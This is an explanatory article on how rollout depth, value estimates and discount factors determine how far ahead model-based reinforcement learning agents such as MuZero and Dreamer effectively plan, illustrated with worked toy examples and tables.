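# Planning Horizon and Evaluation Discount in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents

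## Rewards, discounting and learned models

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trial and error. Each time the agent acts, its environment changes and it receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to collect more total reward. In *model-based* reinforcement learning, the agent also learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan. Two examples are MuZero, which DeepMind built to play board games and Atari video games, and Dreamer, a series of agents that learn their behaviour from simulated experience. Both simulate a short stretch of the future and use a learned estimate for the rest. A separate setting, the discount factor, determines how much later rewards count. Researchers have used "planning horizon" for both the length of the simulated stretch and the span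 that the discount factor implies, so it is easy to misjudge how far ahead such an agent plans.

### A small decision problem

A toy example from Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces most of the vocabulary. An agent moves up or down a column of five cells. The top cell is a dead end, the bottom cell is the goal, and the three cells between them are labeled A, B and C from top to bottom. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. The game ends when the agent reaches either end of the column.

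The *state* is the cell in which the agent stands. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the best policy here is to go down in every state. A *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical form of such problems, combines the states and actions with a rule for how actions change the state, a rule for the rewards they give, and a starting point. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Every move in the column succeeds, but in general the process specifies only the probability of each outcome.

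Real tasks fit this form less well. One frame of an Atari game may not show which way the ball is moving, so agents usually use the last four frames as their state. Castro (2025) argues in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that even with four frames, the agent sees only part of the true state.

### What a discount factor does

The agent needs a way to add up rewards that arrive at different times. The usual one is the *discounted return*:

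G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the next action, r₁ the reward for the one after, and so on. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. An agent that walks down from A collects rewards of 0, 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.9 its return is 0.9² = 0.81.

According to Murphy, γ keeps the sum of rewards finite when the task never ends and makes the agent prefer earlier rewards to later ones. With γ = 1, an agent in cell B can move up to A before heading for the goal and still receive the same reward of 1. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so an agent in A or B has no reason to move down.

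The discount factor γ can also be read as the probability that the game continues after each step. A reward n steps away then has probability γⁿ of arriving, which equals its discounted weight, and the game lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average. This average is the *discount horizon*, and a reward delayed by that many steps has a weight of about 37%. The table also lists the half-life, the delay at which the weight is one half.

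| Discount factor | Discount horizon | Half-life | Weight after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 6.6 steps | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 69 steps | 0.37 |
| 0.997 | 333 steps | 231 steps | 0.74 |

Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.997 more than triples the effective horizon. A reward a thousand steps away keeps about 5% of its weight at 0.997 and about 0.004% at 0.99.

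The discount horizon is a time scale, and rewards beyond it still count. If every step gives the same reward, those later rewards make up roughly 37% of the return. The horizon is measured in steps, whose length in seconds depends on the task. Atari agents usually hold each action for four frames, and the console shows 60 frames a second, so 333 steps last about 22 seconds.

### Values and bootstrapping

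The *value function* gives, for each state, the return that the agent can expect from there. It depends on the policy. Under the best policy, with γ = 0.9, the values in the column are 1 for C, 0.9 for B and 0.81 for A. These numbers obey a rule, the *Bellman equation*:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ · E V(s′) ]

In words, a state is worth the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. R(s, a) is the reward, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over possible next states. In cell B, going down is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and going up is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 ≈ 0.73, so down is the better move.

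The same arithmetic works in A. An agent there that knows the value of B can choose correctly by looking one step ahead, even though the reward is three moves away, because the value of B already takes that reward into account.

An agent does not start out with correct values, though. It can learn them by *bootstrapping*, which means using its own value estimate in place of rewards that it has not yet observed or simulated. Let all the estimates start at 0. After each move from s to s′ the agent replaces its estimate for s with r + 0.9 × V(s′). Now let it walk from A to the goal three times:

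- On the first walk A and B stay at 0, because the estimates below them are still 0. C becomes 1, because the last move pays 1.
- On the second walk A gets 0.9 × 0 = 0 again, and B becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.
- On the third walk A becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and all three estimates are right.

The information travels back one cell per walk. (In practice the agent moves its estimate only part of the way towards the new figure each time, because rewards and transitions may be random.)

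Alternatively, the agent can wait until the game ends and add up the rewards it actually received. This avoids relying on a doubtful estimate, but the sum of many random rewards is noisy, and the agent learns nothing until the end. Bootstrapping is quicker, but errors in one estimate spread to others. If the agent wrongly estimates the value of C as 0.5, its next updates set B to 0.45 and A to 0.405. The gap between an estimate and the true discounted future reward is called *value error*, and it matters a good deal for agents that bootstrap at the end of a short simulation.

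A discount factor close to 1 also makes values slower to compute. When the rules of the environment are known, an agent can apply the Bellman equation to every state repeatedly, and each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Guaranteeing a hundredfold reduction takes 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9, 459 at 0.99 and 1,533 at 0.997. This guarantee is lost when a neural network replaces the table of values. Murphy describes how estimates can diverge when an agent combines an approximate value function, bootstrapping, and data from a policy other than the one it is learning about.

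### World models and the two kinds of planning

A *world model* is a learned function that takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward. For the column, it could be a short list of entries such as "B, down: C, reward 0". For an Atari game, it is a neural network, and the state it predicts is often an internal list of numbers rather than an image.

A *rollout* is a sequence of steps that the agent predicts without taking them, by feeding each of the model's predictions back in as the next input. The *rollout depth*, H, is the number of steps the agent predicts before it stops and uses a value estimate. From A, the rollout "down, down" passes through B and ends in C at depth 2. Discounting the value estimate for C twice gives 0.81, which is correct even though the rollout does not reach the goal.

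Planning with a learned model is appealing because real experience can be hard to collect. Murphy gives the example of a robot hand at OpenAI that needed 100 years' worth of simulated practice to learn to manipulate a Rubik's cube. The drawback is *model error*, the gap between what the model predicts and what the environment does. Suppose the model has wrongly learned that "down" from B leads back to A. The rollout then goes from A to B to A, and every later prediction starts from the wrong state. Planning can make this problem worse because a planner may favour actions that lead to states where the agent has no data and the model's predictions are unreliable. Most agents therefore alternate between acting, refitting the model and improving the policy.

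Agents use rollouts in two ways. In *decision-time planning*, the agent simulates possible futures from its current state, takes the action with the best simulated outcome, and repeats the process from the new state. The simplest version examines every sequence of actions, which soon becomes impractical. An Atari controller allows 18 actions, so there are already about 1.9 million possible five-step sequences. *Monte Carlo tree search*, the method MuZero uses, examines only some sequences. It grows a tree of simulated moves, favouring actions that have scored well or that it has rarely tried, and uses the value network to estimate the value of each newly reached state.

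*Model-predictive control* also replans at each step, but in its common form it searches for one fixed sequence of actions. This difference from tree search can change the first move. Murphy reproduces a two-step problem in which going down gives a certain reward of 20. Going up leads with equal probability to one of two states, each of which gives 30 for the right next move and 0 for the wrong one. The right move differs between the two states, so a fixed plan that begins with "up" averages only 15, and the agent goes down. A planner that accounts for seeing the state before choosing the second move goes up and gets 30. Replanning after every step usually reduces this weakness, but it can't help here because the agent has already gone down.

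In *background planning*, the agent uses simulated rollouts only to train its policy. It then acts by running the policy on the current state, without further simulation. Dreamer works this way. Its direct predecessor, PlaNet, used model-predictive control instead, so similar models can support either kind of planning. Decision-time planning is slower at each decision than background planning, but it lets the agent pursue a new reward function with the same model, without first retraining a policy.

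Because of this distinction, "looking 15 steps ahead" describes what a tree-search agent does before each move, but for Dreamer it describes the simulated sequences that shaped the policy during training.

### Two discount factors

So far γ has been a single number, but it has two roles, and its value can differ between them. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) separate these roles in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. The *evaluation discount* is part of the problem and is used to measure the agent's performance, so the agent cannot change it. The *planning discount*, which they call the guidance discount factor, is a setting the agent uses to compute its plans and values. In their setup, the agent finds the policy that is best in its learned model under the planning discount, and they then score that policy in the true environment under the evaluation discount.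 They argue for making the planning discount smaller than the evaluation discount when the model is learned from little data.

Jiang and colleagues treat "planning discount" and "planning horizon" as interchangeable because in some tree-search planners the user sets the search depth to 1/(1−γ), so one number determines both. The two terms are not interchangeable for MuZero and Dreamer, each of which has its own limits on simulation and a separate discount factor.

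Atari researchers report undiscounted game scores, which amounts to an evaluation discount of 1, yet most of the agents maximise a discounted sum. These two objectives can differ greatly because a game can run for thousands of steps. In the early benchmark experiments, play was stopped after five minutes, or 4,500 steps at four frames each. Castro points out that the best policy depends on γ, so agents with different discount factors are solving different problems, and their results are comparable only under a shared evaluation discount. He wants papers to state both the agent's discount and the evaluation discount, which they seldom do.

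The mismatch between a discounted training objective and an undiscounted score can lower the score even if learning is perfect. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) built small tasks with a 12-step limit and an undiscounted score, then computed the exact optimal policy for each discount factor γ. In one task, the agent must accept a small loss now for a large gain later, and a high γ does better. In another, an agent with a high γ takes a long route to the larger prize first and runs out of time before it can fetch the smaller one, while an agent with a low γ fetches the nearer, smaller prize first and collects both. The researchers conclude that the best γ depends on the task and can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

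The main reason not to train with γ = 1 when the score is undiscounted is that training tends to go badly. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the general view that the discount factor should ideally come from the task, but that deep reinforcement learning is markedly more stable with a lower one, even when the objective has no discounting. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022) directly compares discount factors of 0.99, 0.9975 and 1 on three reasoning tasks of up to 2,000 steps, using agents that learned without a world model. Discounting improved the undiscounted score. This agrees with earlier work, but three tasks and one family of algorithms are thin evidence for a general rule. In practice, the planning discount partly reflects what matters in the task and is partly set to make training work.

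An Atari agent might simulate 15 steps with its world model, train with γ = 0.997, and earn its score over a whole game. The simulation covers one second of play, the discount horizon of 333 steps covers 22 seconds, and the score may cover many minutes. How far away can a reward be and still change the agent's current action?

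## How much a distant reward counts when a rollout ends in a value estimate

An agent with a 15-step rollout can still choose its next move because of a reward 200 steps away. Whether it does depends on what it adds to the score where the simulation stops. MuZero, Dreamer and similar agents add a value estimate, so a simulated future gets the score

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ^(H−1) · r_(H−1) + γ^H · V(s_H)

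Here s_H is the state in which the rollout ends. Murphy calls this sum an n-step return, writing n for H. IRIS is an Atari agent that learns its behaviour inside a world model. *Transformers Are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) explains that IRIS needs the last term because its rollouts have a fixed length, so it can't add up rewards until the game ends.

The *delay* of a reward is the number of actions that come before the one that earns it. The reward for the next action has delay 0. A 15-step rollout therefore contains the rewards with delays 0 to 14, and the value estimate covers those with delays of 15 or more.

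### The weight of a reward beyond the rollout

Suppose the value estimate is exact. Then V(s_H) equals the average discounted reward that the agent will collect from s_H onwards, under the same γ and the policy that it will really follow:

V(s_H) = E[ r_H + γ · r_(H+1) + γ² · r_(H+2) + … ]

In the score G, γ^H multiplies this whole sum. A reward at delay d, beyond the end of the rollout, has weight γ^(d−H) inside V, and multiplying by γ^H gives γ^d. Rewards inside the rollout also have weight γ^d. The weight therefore does not depend on the rollout depth H, and a reward at delay 200 counts as much after a one-step rollout as after a 100-step one. In the five-cell column, rollouts of one, two and three steps from A give the same score, 0.81.

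If the value estimate is removed or set to zero everywhere, rewards with delays below H keep their weight of γ^d, and every later reward has a weight of zero. In *Dream to Control*, the first Dreamer paper, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) describe the resulting behaviour as shortsighted. They trained one version of their agent on the simulated rewards alone and another with a learned value estimate at the end, and varied the rollout depth. The version with the value estimate was less sensitive to depth, as expected from the formula.

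In an intermediate case, the rollout ends in a value estimate trained with a different discount factor, γ_v. This could happen if a programmer raises the planner's discount factor but keeps the old value network. A reward beyond the rollout then has weight γ^H · γ_v^(d−H), because the planner's discount factor applies for the first H steps and the network's applies for the rest.

The table gives the weights for γ = 0.997 and H = 15.

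| Delay of the reward | Exact V | No V | V trained with γ_v = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| 14 | 0.959 | 0.959 | 0.959 |
| 15 | 0.956 | 0 | 0.956 |
| 50 | 0.861 | 0 | 0.672 |
| 100 | 0.740 | 0 | 0.407 |
| 300 | 0.406 | 0 | 0.055 |

The "Exact V" column assumes that the value network is accurate for the states in which rollouts end, uses the planner's discount, and describes the policy that the agent will follow after the rollout. It also assumes that the network has had enough updates for information about the reward to reach those states, and that the world model is right about the H simulated steps. Real agents meet these conditions only roughly, so the rewards that influence their choices can lie much less far ahead than γ implies.

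### A near reward against a far one

The weight on a distant reward matters only when it changes the agent's choice. Suppose the agent chooses between a reward of 1 at delay 5 and a reward of 2 at delay d, again with γ = 0.997 and H = 15. What is the largest d at which it still chooses the reward of 2?

With an exact value estimate, the agent waits for the larger reward as long as 2 × 0.997^d is greater than 0.997^5, regardless of H. This means the extra delay, d − 5, must be shorter than the half-life of 230.7 steps. The break-even point is d = 235.7, so the agent chooses the larger reward at a delay of 235 steps and the smaller one at 236.

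Without a value estimate, the agent prefers the larger reward up to a delay of 14, the longest delay that fits inside the rollout. At a delay of 15, the larger reward's weight falls from 0.959 to zero, so the agent takes the reward of 1 no matter how large the later reward is.

If the value network has a discount of 0.99, the condition becomes 2 × 0.997^15 × 0.99^(d−15) > 0.997^5. Taking logarithms gives d < 80.98, so the agent waits at most 80 steps. Each extra simulated step replaces one factor of 0.99 with 0.997 and raises the break-even point by about 0.7 steps, so even a 100-step rollout raises it only to about 141. Retraining the value network with γ = 0.997 would raise it to 235.7 without changing the rollout.

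The mismatched discounts can reverse the agent's preference between two rewards as they get closer, even if it learns nothing new. Suppose the larger reward comes 75 steps after the smaller one. When the smaller reward is 50 steps away, both lie beyond the rollout and only the network's discount separates them. The agent prefers the smaller reward, because 2 × 0.99^75 = 0.94 is less than 1. When the smaller reward is 5 steps away and the larger one is 80 steps away, the agent prefers the larger one. A single discount factor prevents this reversal, because the comparison then depends only on the rewards' sizes and the number of steps between them.

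When rewards arrive steadily, most of the score can come from the value estimate. If every step gives a reward of 1 and γ = 0.997, the discounted total is 1/(1−0.997) = 333.3. The 15 simulated rewards contribute 14.7 of this, and the value estimate contributes the other 318.6, or 95.6%. The value estimate's share is γ^H, where H is the rollout depth, so the rollout would need to be 231 steps deep before the simulated rewards made up half the total.

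A value estimate affects a choice only when different actions lead to end states with different values. If the rewards after the rollout are the same whatever the agent does, V(s_H) is the same at the end of every rollout and cancels when the agent compares them. The choice then depends only on how the rollouts differ in their first 15 rewards, so the 95.6% figure does not measure the value estimate's influence on the decision.

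### Averaging over several rollout depths

Dreamer's score is slightly more complicated than G. The agent takes one simulated sequence and computes a return that bootstraps after one step, another that bootstraps after two, and so on up to H. It then averages them. Writing G(n) for the return that bootstraps after n steps, this *λ-return* is

G_λ = (1−λ) · [ G(1) + λ · G(2) + … + λ^(H−2) · G(H−1) ] + λ^(H−1) · G(H)

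where λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.95 and H = 15, the one-step return gets 5% of the weight, the two-step return 4.75%, and the shares shrink by a twentieth each time. The full 15-step return gets everything left over, which is 0.95^14, or 49%. In general the bracket's shares add up to 1 − λ^(H−1), so all the shares together make exactly 1.

If V is exact, every G(n) gives a reward at delay d the weight γ^d in expectation. The λ-return is a weighted average of H such returns, so it also gives the reward weight γ^d, whatever λ is. The same argument holds for any mixture of n-step returns whose shares add up to 1. Daley, White and Machado (2024) study this family of mixtures in *Averaging n-step Returns Reduces Variance in Reinforcement Learning*.

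λ does change how the reward enters the score. Returns that bootstrap after more than d steps include the reward at delay d directly, and their shares add up to λ^d. The rest of the reward's weight comes through the value estimate. At delay 14 and λ = 0.95, only 49% of the weight comes from direct simulation, even though the rollout reaches that reward.

If V is zero, only the direct part remains, with weight γ^d · λ^d. The agent then behaves as if its discount factor were 0.997 × 0.95 = 0.947, and rewards beyond H don't count. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) gives the time scale as 1/(1−γλ), the average number of steps of observed costs or rewards before the value estimate replaces the rest. With these settings, it is 19 steps, compared with a discount horizon of 333.

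γ and λ both multiply once per step, but they affect bias differently. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) explains the difference for an agent whose goal is the undiscounted total reward. Setting γ below 1 biases learning however accurate the value function is, because it gives later rewards less weight in the objective, whereas setting λ below 1 causes bias only when the value function is inaccurate.

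Their experiments used real trajectories in a physics simulator rather than a learned world model, but the same algebra applies. For a simulated two-legged walker, averaged over nine runs, the best results came from γ between 0.99 and 0.995 and λ between 0.96 and 0.99. Those values of γ give discount horizons of 100 to 200 steps, while 1/(1−γλ) is only about 20 to 67 steps. The walker therefore did best when most of the later reward entered through the value function. Schulman and colleagues attribute this to λ introducing much less bias than γ when the value function is reasonably accurate. They also found that λ = 0, which bootstraps after a single step, caused too much bias and poor performance, so the value function was evidently not close to exact.

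### How fast reward information spreads backwards

An agent has to learn exact value estimates, and rollout depth matters a great deal in that learning. In a simple example, all estimates start at zero, and the only reward comes on the sixtieth move from the agent's current state. In each round of training, the agent updates its estimate for every state along the route, using the estimates from the round before.

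With one-step updates, the reward's value moves back one state per round, as it did in the column, and takes 60 rounds to reach the current state. With 15-step rollouts, the first round gives correct values to all states within 15 moves of the reward. The second round extends this to 30 moves, the third to 45, and the fourth reaches the current state. Until then the estimate there is zero, even though the formula gives the reward a weight of 0.997^59 = 0.84.

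Averaging over returns of different lengths slows the spread of a distant reward's value back to the current state. With a λ-return at λ = 0.95, only 49% of the weight in each round is on the full 15-step return, so after four rounds the current state has received 0.49^4, or about 6%, of the right value. It receives the rest over several more rounds.

Value estimates take longer to converge when rewards never stop than when there is a single reward, because each state's value depends on rewards arbitrarily far ahead. Daley and colleagues show that updating with an n-step return multiplies the largest value error by at most γ^n per round, and that a weighted average of n-step returns multiplies it by at most the same weighted average of the γ^n factors. At γ = 0.997, guaranteeing a hundredfold reduction in this error takes 1,533 rounds of one-step updates or 103 rounds of 15-step updates,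 though each 15-step round requires more simulation.

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of the same algorithm on recorded data, one with one-step updates and the other with 64-step updates. They used a task they call the combination lock, a row of 256 to 4,096 states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Each step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the end. Both versions had the same undiscounted objective and the same correct values. On the longest lock, value information must pass through 4,096 updates in the one-step version and 64 in the 64-step version. The one-step version's performance fell faster as the lock got longer, and its value errors were high.

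Besides slowness, the accumulation of one-step errors helps explain high value errors at the end of training. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a short derivation. The *residual* is the mismatch between a state's estimate and its one-step target. On a fixed route with a known final value and no discounting, the value error at any state equals the sum of the residuals from that state to the end. If the residuals are random and only weakly related, their sum grows with the square root of the number of steps. A network with typical residuals of 0.1 will be wrong by about 2 at the start of a 400-step route. The training loss looks small throughout because it measures each residual separately.

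Longer updates leave fewer links in this chain, but they can be biased when the agent learns from stored experience, because the recorded actions may be worse than those the current policy would take. A 15-step return then includes the results of those worse actions. Xu and colleagues show that this bias is systematic, so more data will not average it out. Their method extends an update through a recorded action only if the value network's estimate for that action is at least as high as its estimate for the best of several alternatives. The method outperformed fixed-length updates on their long robotics tasks, even though most of its updates covered only one or a few steps.

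Using a world model avoids this problem. In Dreamer, for instance, a rollout starts from a state in the stored data, and the current policy chooses every simulated action. The returns therefore reflect the current policy, however old the data are, but their accuracy depends on the model's predictions for those steps.

### How much value error reaches the decision

If the value estimate at the end of the rollout is wrong by ε, the score G is wrong by γ^H · ε. Deeper rollouts shrink this error, but only slightly when the discount factor is close to 1. At γ = 0.997 and H = 15, the factor γ^H is 0.956, so an error of 10 points in V still shifts the score by 9.56. Reducing the factor to one half at this discount would take a rollout of 231 steps. At γ = 0.99, 15 steps give a factor of 0.86.

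The λ-return does slightly worse by this measure, because some of its weight goes to returns that bootstrap early. With λ = 0.95 and H = 15, the worst-case factor is 0.968, about the same as for a plain rollout of 10.7 steps. But the averaging reduces noise. Daley and colleagues prove that a mixture with the same worst-case factor as an n-step return has strictly lower variance, unless the random errors at different steps are perfectly correlated. An agent with a world model can also reduce noise by running more simulations from the same state, but those take computation too.

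*SeeUPO* (2026) bounds the bias of the estimator that Schulman and colleagues use, which subtracts the current state's value estimate from the λ-return. The bound is the value function's largest error multiplied by (1+γ−2γλ)/(1−γλ), which falls from 1+γ at λ = 0 to 1 at λ = 1. With γ = 0.997, the multiplier is still 1.94 at λ = 0.95 and 1.77 at λ = 0.99, so most of the fall occurs between λ = 0.99 and λ = 1. Part of the bound comes from the error in the current state's value estimate, which is the same for every action and so does not affect how the actions compare.

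If the value network used at the end of the rollout rates every state 10 points too high, the agent still ranks its actions the same way, as long as all the rollouts have the same length. But overrating a single end state by 2 points can reverse a choice. The agent can therefore make good decisions without exact value estimates, even though the weight formula relies on them.

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, have a neat example of this. Their agent starts in the third cell of a row of ten, and with γ = 0.9 the best policy always moves right. They halve the discount factor that the agent uses and add a guess at each state's value to make up for the lost rewards. When the guess is zero everywhere, the agent acts on near rewards only and gets a poor result. They then try two other guesses:

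- The values of a policy that moves at random. These are far too low, but they follow the same trend along the row as the true values, and the agent finds the best policy.
- The values of the shortsighted policy. From the starting cell this policy earns more than random movement does, yet its values point the agent the wrong way and it misses the best policy.

An inaccurate value estimate can thus be good enough if it ranks the end states correctly. The example also shows that bootstrapping from a shortsighted policy's values is risky, because the agent may keep that policy's preferences even when its rollouts extend further into the future.

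### Why simulate more than one step?

If the value estimate were exact for the best policy, the agent would have no reason to plan beyond the next step. Cheng and colleagues note that an agent with the optimal value function can act on the next step alone, as the agent in the five-cell column could. Schulman and colleagues describe the same effect more generally, saying that an exact value function turns an action's delayed consequences into an immediate signal.

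Rollouts are useful because agents have to learn their value estimates and those estimates are wrong. They help with some of the learning by spreading reward information backward faster. Their benefit when the agent chooses an action is harder to see, because discounting over 15 steps reduces a fixed error in the value estimate by only 4.4% at γ = 0.997.

How much a rollout reduces the error depends on which residuals it removes. Xu and colleagues' sum of residuals carries over to the discounted case, with each residual multiplied by γ once for every step of delay. The error of a one-step lookahead includes the residuals at all later steps. A 15-step rollout with an accurate model replaces the estimates for the first 15 steps with predicted rewards, so the residuals at those steps no longer matter. If the residuals are equally large at every step, the first 15 make up a small part of the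 total error and the reduction is only 4.4%, but if they are concentrated in the near future, the rollout can remove most of the error.

Suppose that moving left leads to a fall three steps later, which loses 10 points, and that the value network has not yet learned about the fall. A one-step lookahead overrates "left" by almost 10 points. A 15-step rollout predicts the fall and subtracts the penalty, so the value network only has to estimate the value of the position at the end of the rollout. That estimate may well be easier to make. In a ball game, for example, the network would otherwise have to predict from the current positions whether the paddle will meet the ball, but after 15 steps the ball has already bounced back or gone past.

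Rollouts also let an agent improve on the policy behind its value estimate. V(s₁) estimates the return if the agent follows its current policy from the next step on. If that policy makes a mistake two steps later, the estimate includes the resulting loss of reward. A planner that tries several actions at each of the next 15 steps can find a better action and estimate the return with that action instead. MuZero does this by searching before each move, whereas Dreamer's improvement comes later, when training changes the policy.

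Deeper rollouts don't give the distant reward more weight. An agent that undervalues a reward 200 steps away because its planning discount is too low will still undervalue it at any rollout depth. Deeper rollouts can help when the value estimate is wrong, provided the world model's errors over the extra steps don't add more error than the rollout removes.

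## Search depth, value network and discount in MuZero

MuZero's programmers choose how many simulations it runs before each move, but the depth of each simulation varies, depending on which actions looked promising in earlier ones. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero as a successor to AlphaZero, which plays board games by searching with a perfect simulator of the rules. MuZero searches with a learned model instead, so it doesn't need the rules and can learn Atari games too.

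### One decision, step by step

MuZero uses three learned functions. The *representation function* turns recent observations into a hidden state, a block of numbers written here as s₀. The *dynamics function* takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The *prediction function* takes a hidden state and gives a value estimate V and a probability for each action. These probabilities are the *policy prior*, a guess at which actions the search will favour.

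MuZero's training requires a hidden state only to support accurate predictions of rewards, values and policies, not to resemble a screen or a board. Model error therefore matters in those predictions.

To choose a move, the agent encodes its latest observations as s₀, which becomes the root of a search tree. It then runs simulations one at a time. Each begins with *selection*, in which the agent walks down the tree it has built so far. In every state along the way it takes the action a with the highest score:

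Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average result of the earlier simulations that took action a, N(a) is the number of those simulations, and N is the total for all actions in the state. P(a) is the action's probability under the policy prior, and c is about 1.25. Suppose one action has a prior of 0.7, eight visits and an average of 0.5, while another has a prior of 0.3, two visits and an average of 0.6. Their scores are 0.81 and 1.00, so the next simulation takes the second action. The bonus shrinks as an action collects visits, and an action with a tiny prior may never get a visit.

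Before computing the scores, the agent rescales the Q values so that the lowest in the tree becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If two actions differ only in a reward 1,000 steps away, which has a weight of 5% at γ = 0.997, the rescaling can stretch that small difference over the whole range. A distant reward loses its influence only when nearer rewards or errors in the value estimate cause larger differences between the Q values.

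Selection stops when the agent picks an action it has not yet tried in that state. In the *expansion* stage, the dynamics function predicts the reward and the new hidden state s_l, which is l steps below the root. The prediction function outputs V(s_l) and a policy prior for the new state. Each simulation therefore adds at most one state to the tree.

In the *backup* stage, the agent computes a return for every state s_k on the path from the root to the new state:

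G_k = r_k + γ · r_(k+1) + … + γ^(l−k−1) · r_(l−1) + γ^(l−k) · V(s_l)

Here r_k is the predicted reward for the action that the simulation took in s_k. The agent includes G_k in the running average Q for that action and raises its visit count by one. For example, suppose γ = 0.997, the predicted rewards on the path are 0, 0 and 1, and the value estimate at the end is 20. The return at the root is 0.994 × 1 + 0.991 × 20 = 20.81. If the first action had an average of 20 over four visits, its new average is 20.16.

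At the root, G₀ is the score of an ordinary rollout of depth l, so the weight formula applies to simulations of any depth.

After the last simulation, the agent chooses among the root's actions by their visit counts rather than their average values. This helps it avoid choosing an action whose average is high only because of one bad value estimate. During training, it samples an action with probability proportional to N(a)^(1/T), where N(a) is the action's visit count and T is the temperature. If one action has 40 visits and the other has 10, the agent picks the first 80% of the time at T = 1 and 99.6% of the time at T = 0.25, the setting for the last part of Atari training.

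### Training the model and the value network

The agent stores the games it plays, and training draws short stretches from them. The representation function encodes the start of a stretch, and the dynamics function then runs for K = 5 steps, using the actions that the agent really took. At the start and after each step, training adjusts all three functions together to bring the predictions closer to their targets. The predicted reward should match the observed reward, and the policy prior should match the shares of visits that the search gave to each action. For Atari, the target for the value estimate is

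z = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ⁹r₉ + γ¹⁰ · V_search(s₁₀)

The ten rewards come from the game. V_search is the average result at the root of the search that the agent ran ten decisions later. MuZero thus bootstraps from a search that already looks some way past those ten steps, rather than from the raw output of the value network. With the raw output, information about a reward 333 decisions ahead would need about 33 rounds of updates to reach the present state, and with the search it needs somewhat fewer.

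Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a more data-efficient version called MuZero Reanalyze, which repeats the search on stored games with the latest networks. It uses each stored state about 20 times as often, and its value targets contain five real rewards instead of ten. The researchers say they changed several settings to reuse more data and avoid overfitting. Shorter targets also suit old data because they depend less on the actions of an outdated policy, which cause the bias that Xu and colleagues analysed.

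MuZero's value network for Atari is trained on compressed values, which are roughly the square roots of the originals. Near zero, a difference of 10 points changes the compressed value by 2.3, but near 10,000 it changes it by only 0.06. In a high-scoring game, the network's predictions therefore have to be very precise to reflect a modest reward far ahead, even if the discount factor gives that reward substantial weight.

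### Unroll length, target length, simulations and tree depth

MuZero has several settings that a reader could mistake for its planning horizon.

| Quantity | Atari | Go, chess and shogi |
|---|---|---|
| Unroll length in training (K) | 5 steps | 5 steps |
| Real rewards in the value target | 10, then the search value | All, up to the final result |
| Simulations per decision | 50 | 800 |
| Depth of the search tree | Not fixed, at most 50 | Not fixed, at most 800 |
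| Discount factor | 0.997 | 1 |

MuZero's search can go deeper than the unroll length, which is the number of steps over which the model's predictions are checked in training. *OptionZero* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports tree depth for MuZero agents that ran 50 simulations per decision on 26 Atari games. The average depth was 14.5 steps. The maximum, averaged over the games, was 48.5, so some searches spent nearly all their simulations extending a single line of play. Much of a tree that deep lies beyond the five steps that Schrittwieser and colleagues trained their model to predict.

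In Atari, MuZero makes one decision every four frames, or every fifteenth of a second. The five unrolled steps last a third of a second, the ten real rewards in the value target cover two-thirds of a second, and a search tree of average depth reaches about one second ahead. The discount horizon of 333 decisions lasts 22 seconds. Rewards between about 1 and 22 seconds ahead therefore affect the decision almost entirely through the value network.

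Schrittwieser and colleagues let each Atari game run for up to 30 minutes, or 27,000 decisions, and reported the undiscounted score. At γ = 0.997, a reward at the end of a game that long has a weight of about 10⁻³⁵ at the start. They took 0.997 from R2D2, an earlier model-free Atari agent, not from a test of how far MuZero should plan.

A discount factor also can't help with rewards that the agent never reaches, because the agent has nothing from which to learn their value. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with rare rewards, MuZero scored 0 on average from the standard start, while human testers scored 4,753.

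### Why the horizon in Go is the end of the game

In board games, MuZero follows AlphaZero and does not discount (γ = 1). The only reward comes on the last move and is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The value network learns to predict this result directly, because it is the value target for every position in a stored game. If a mistake leads to a loss 150 moves later, the loss therefore counts in full when the network trains on the position where the mistake occurred.

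The total reward stays finite without a discount because the game ends and gives only one reward. Bootstrapping is also unnecessary, so an error in one value estimate cannot enter the target of another. The targets are noisy, though, because a good position gets a target of −1 if the player later blunders and loses.

Discounting would change which moves are best. Suppose one plan wins for certain after 200 moves, and another ends after 50 moves with a 90% chance of winning and a 10% chance of losing. Without discounting, the plans are worth 1 and 0.8, so the agent chooses the certain win. At γ = 0.997 they are worth 0.55 and 0.69, so it chooses the riskier plan because it ends sooner. Leaving out the discount fits the rules of Go, where a win counts the same however many moves it takes.

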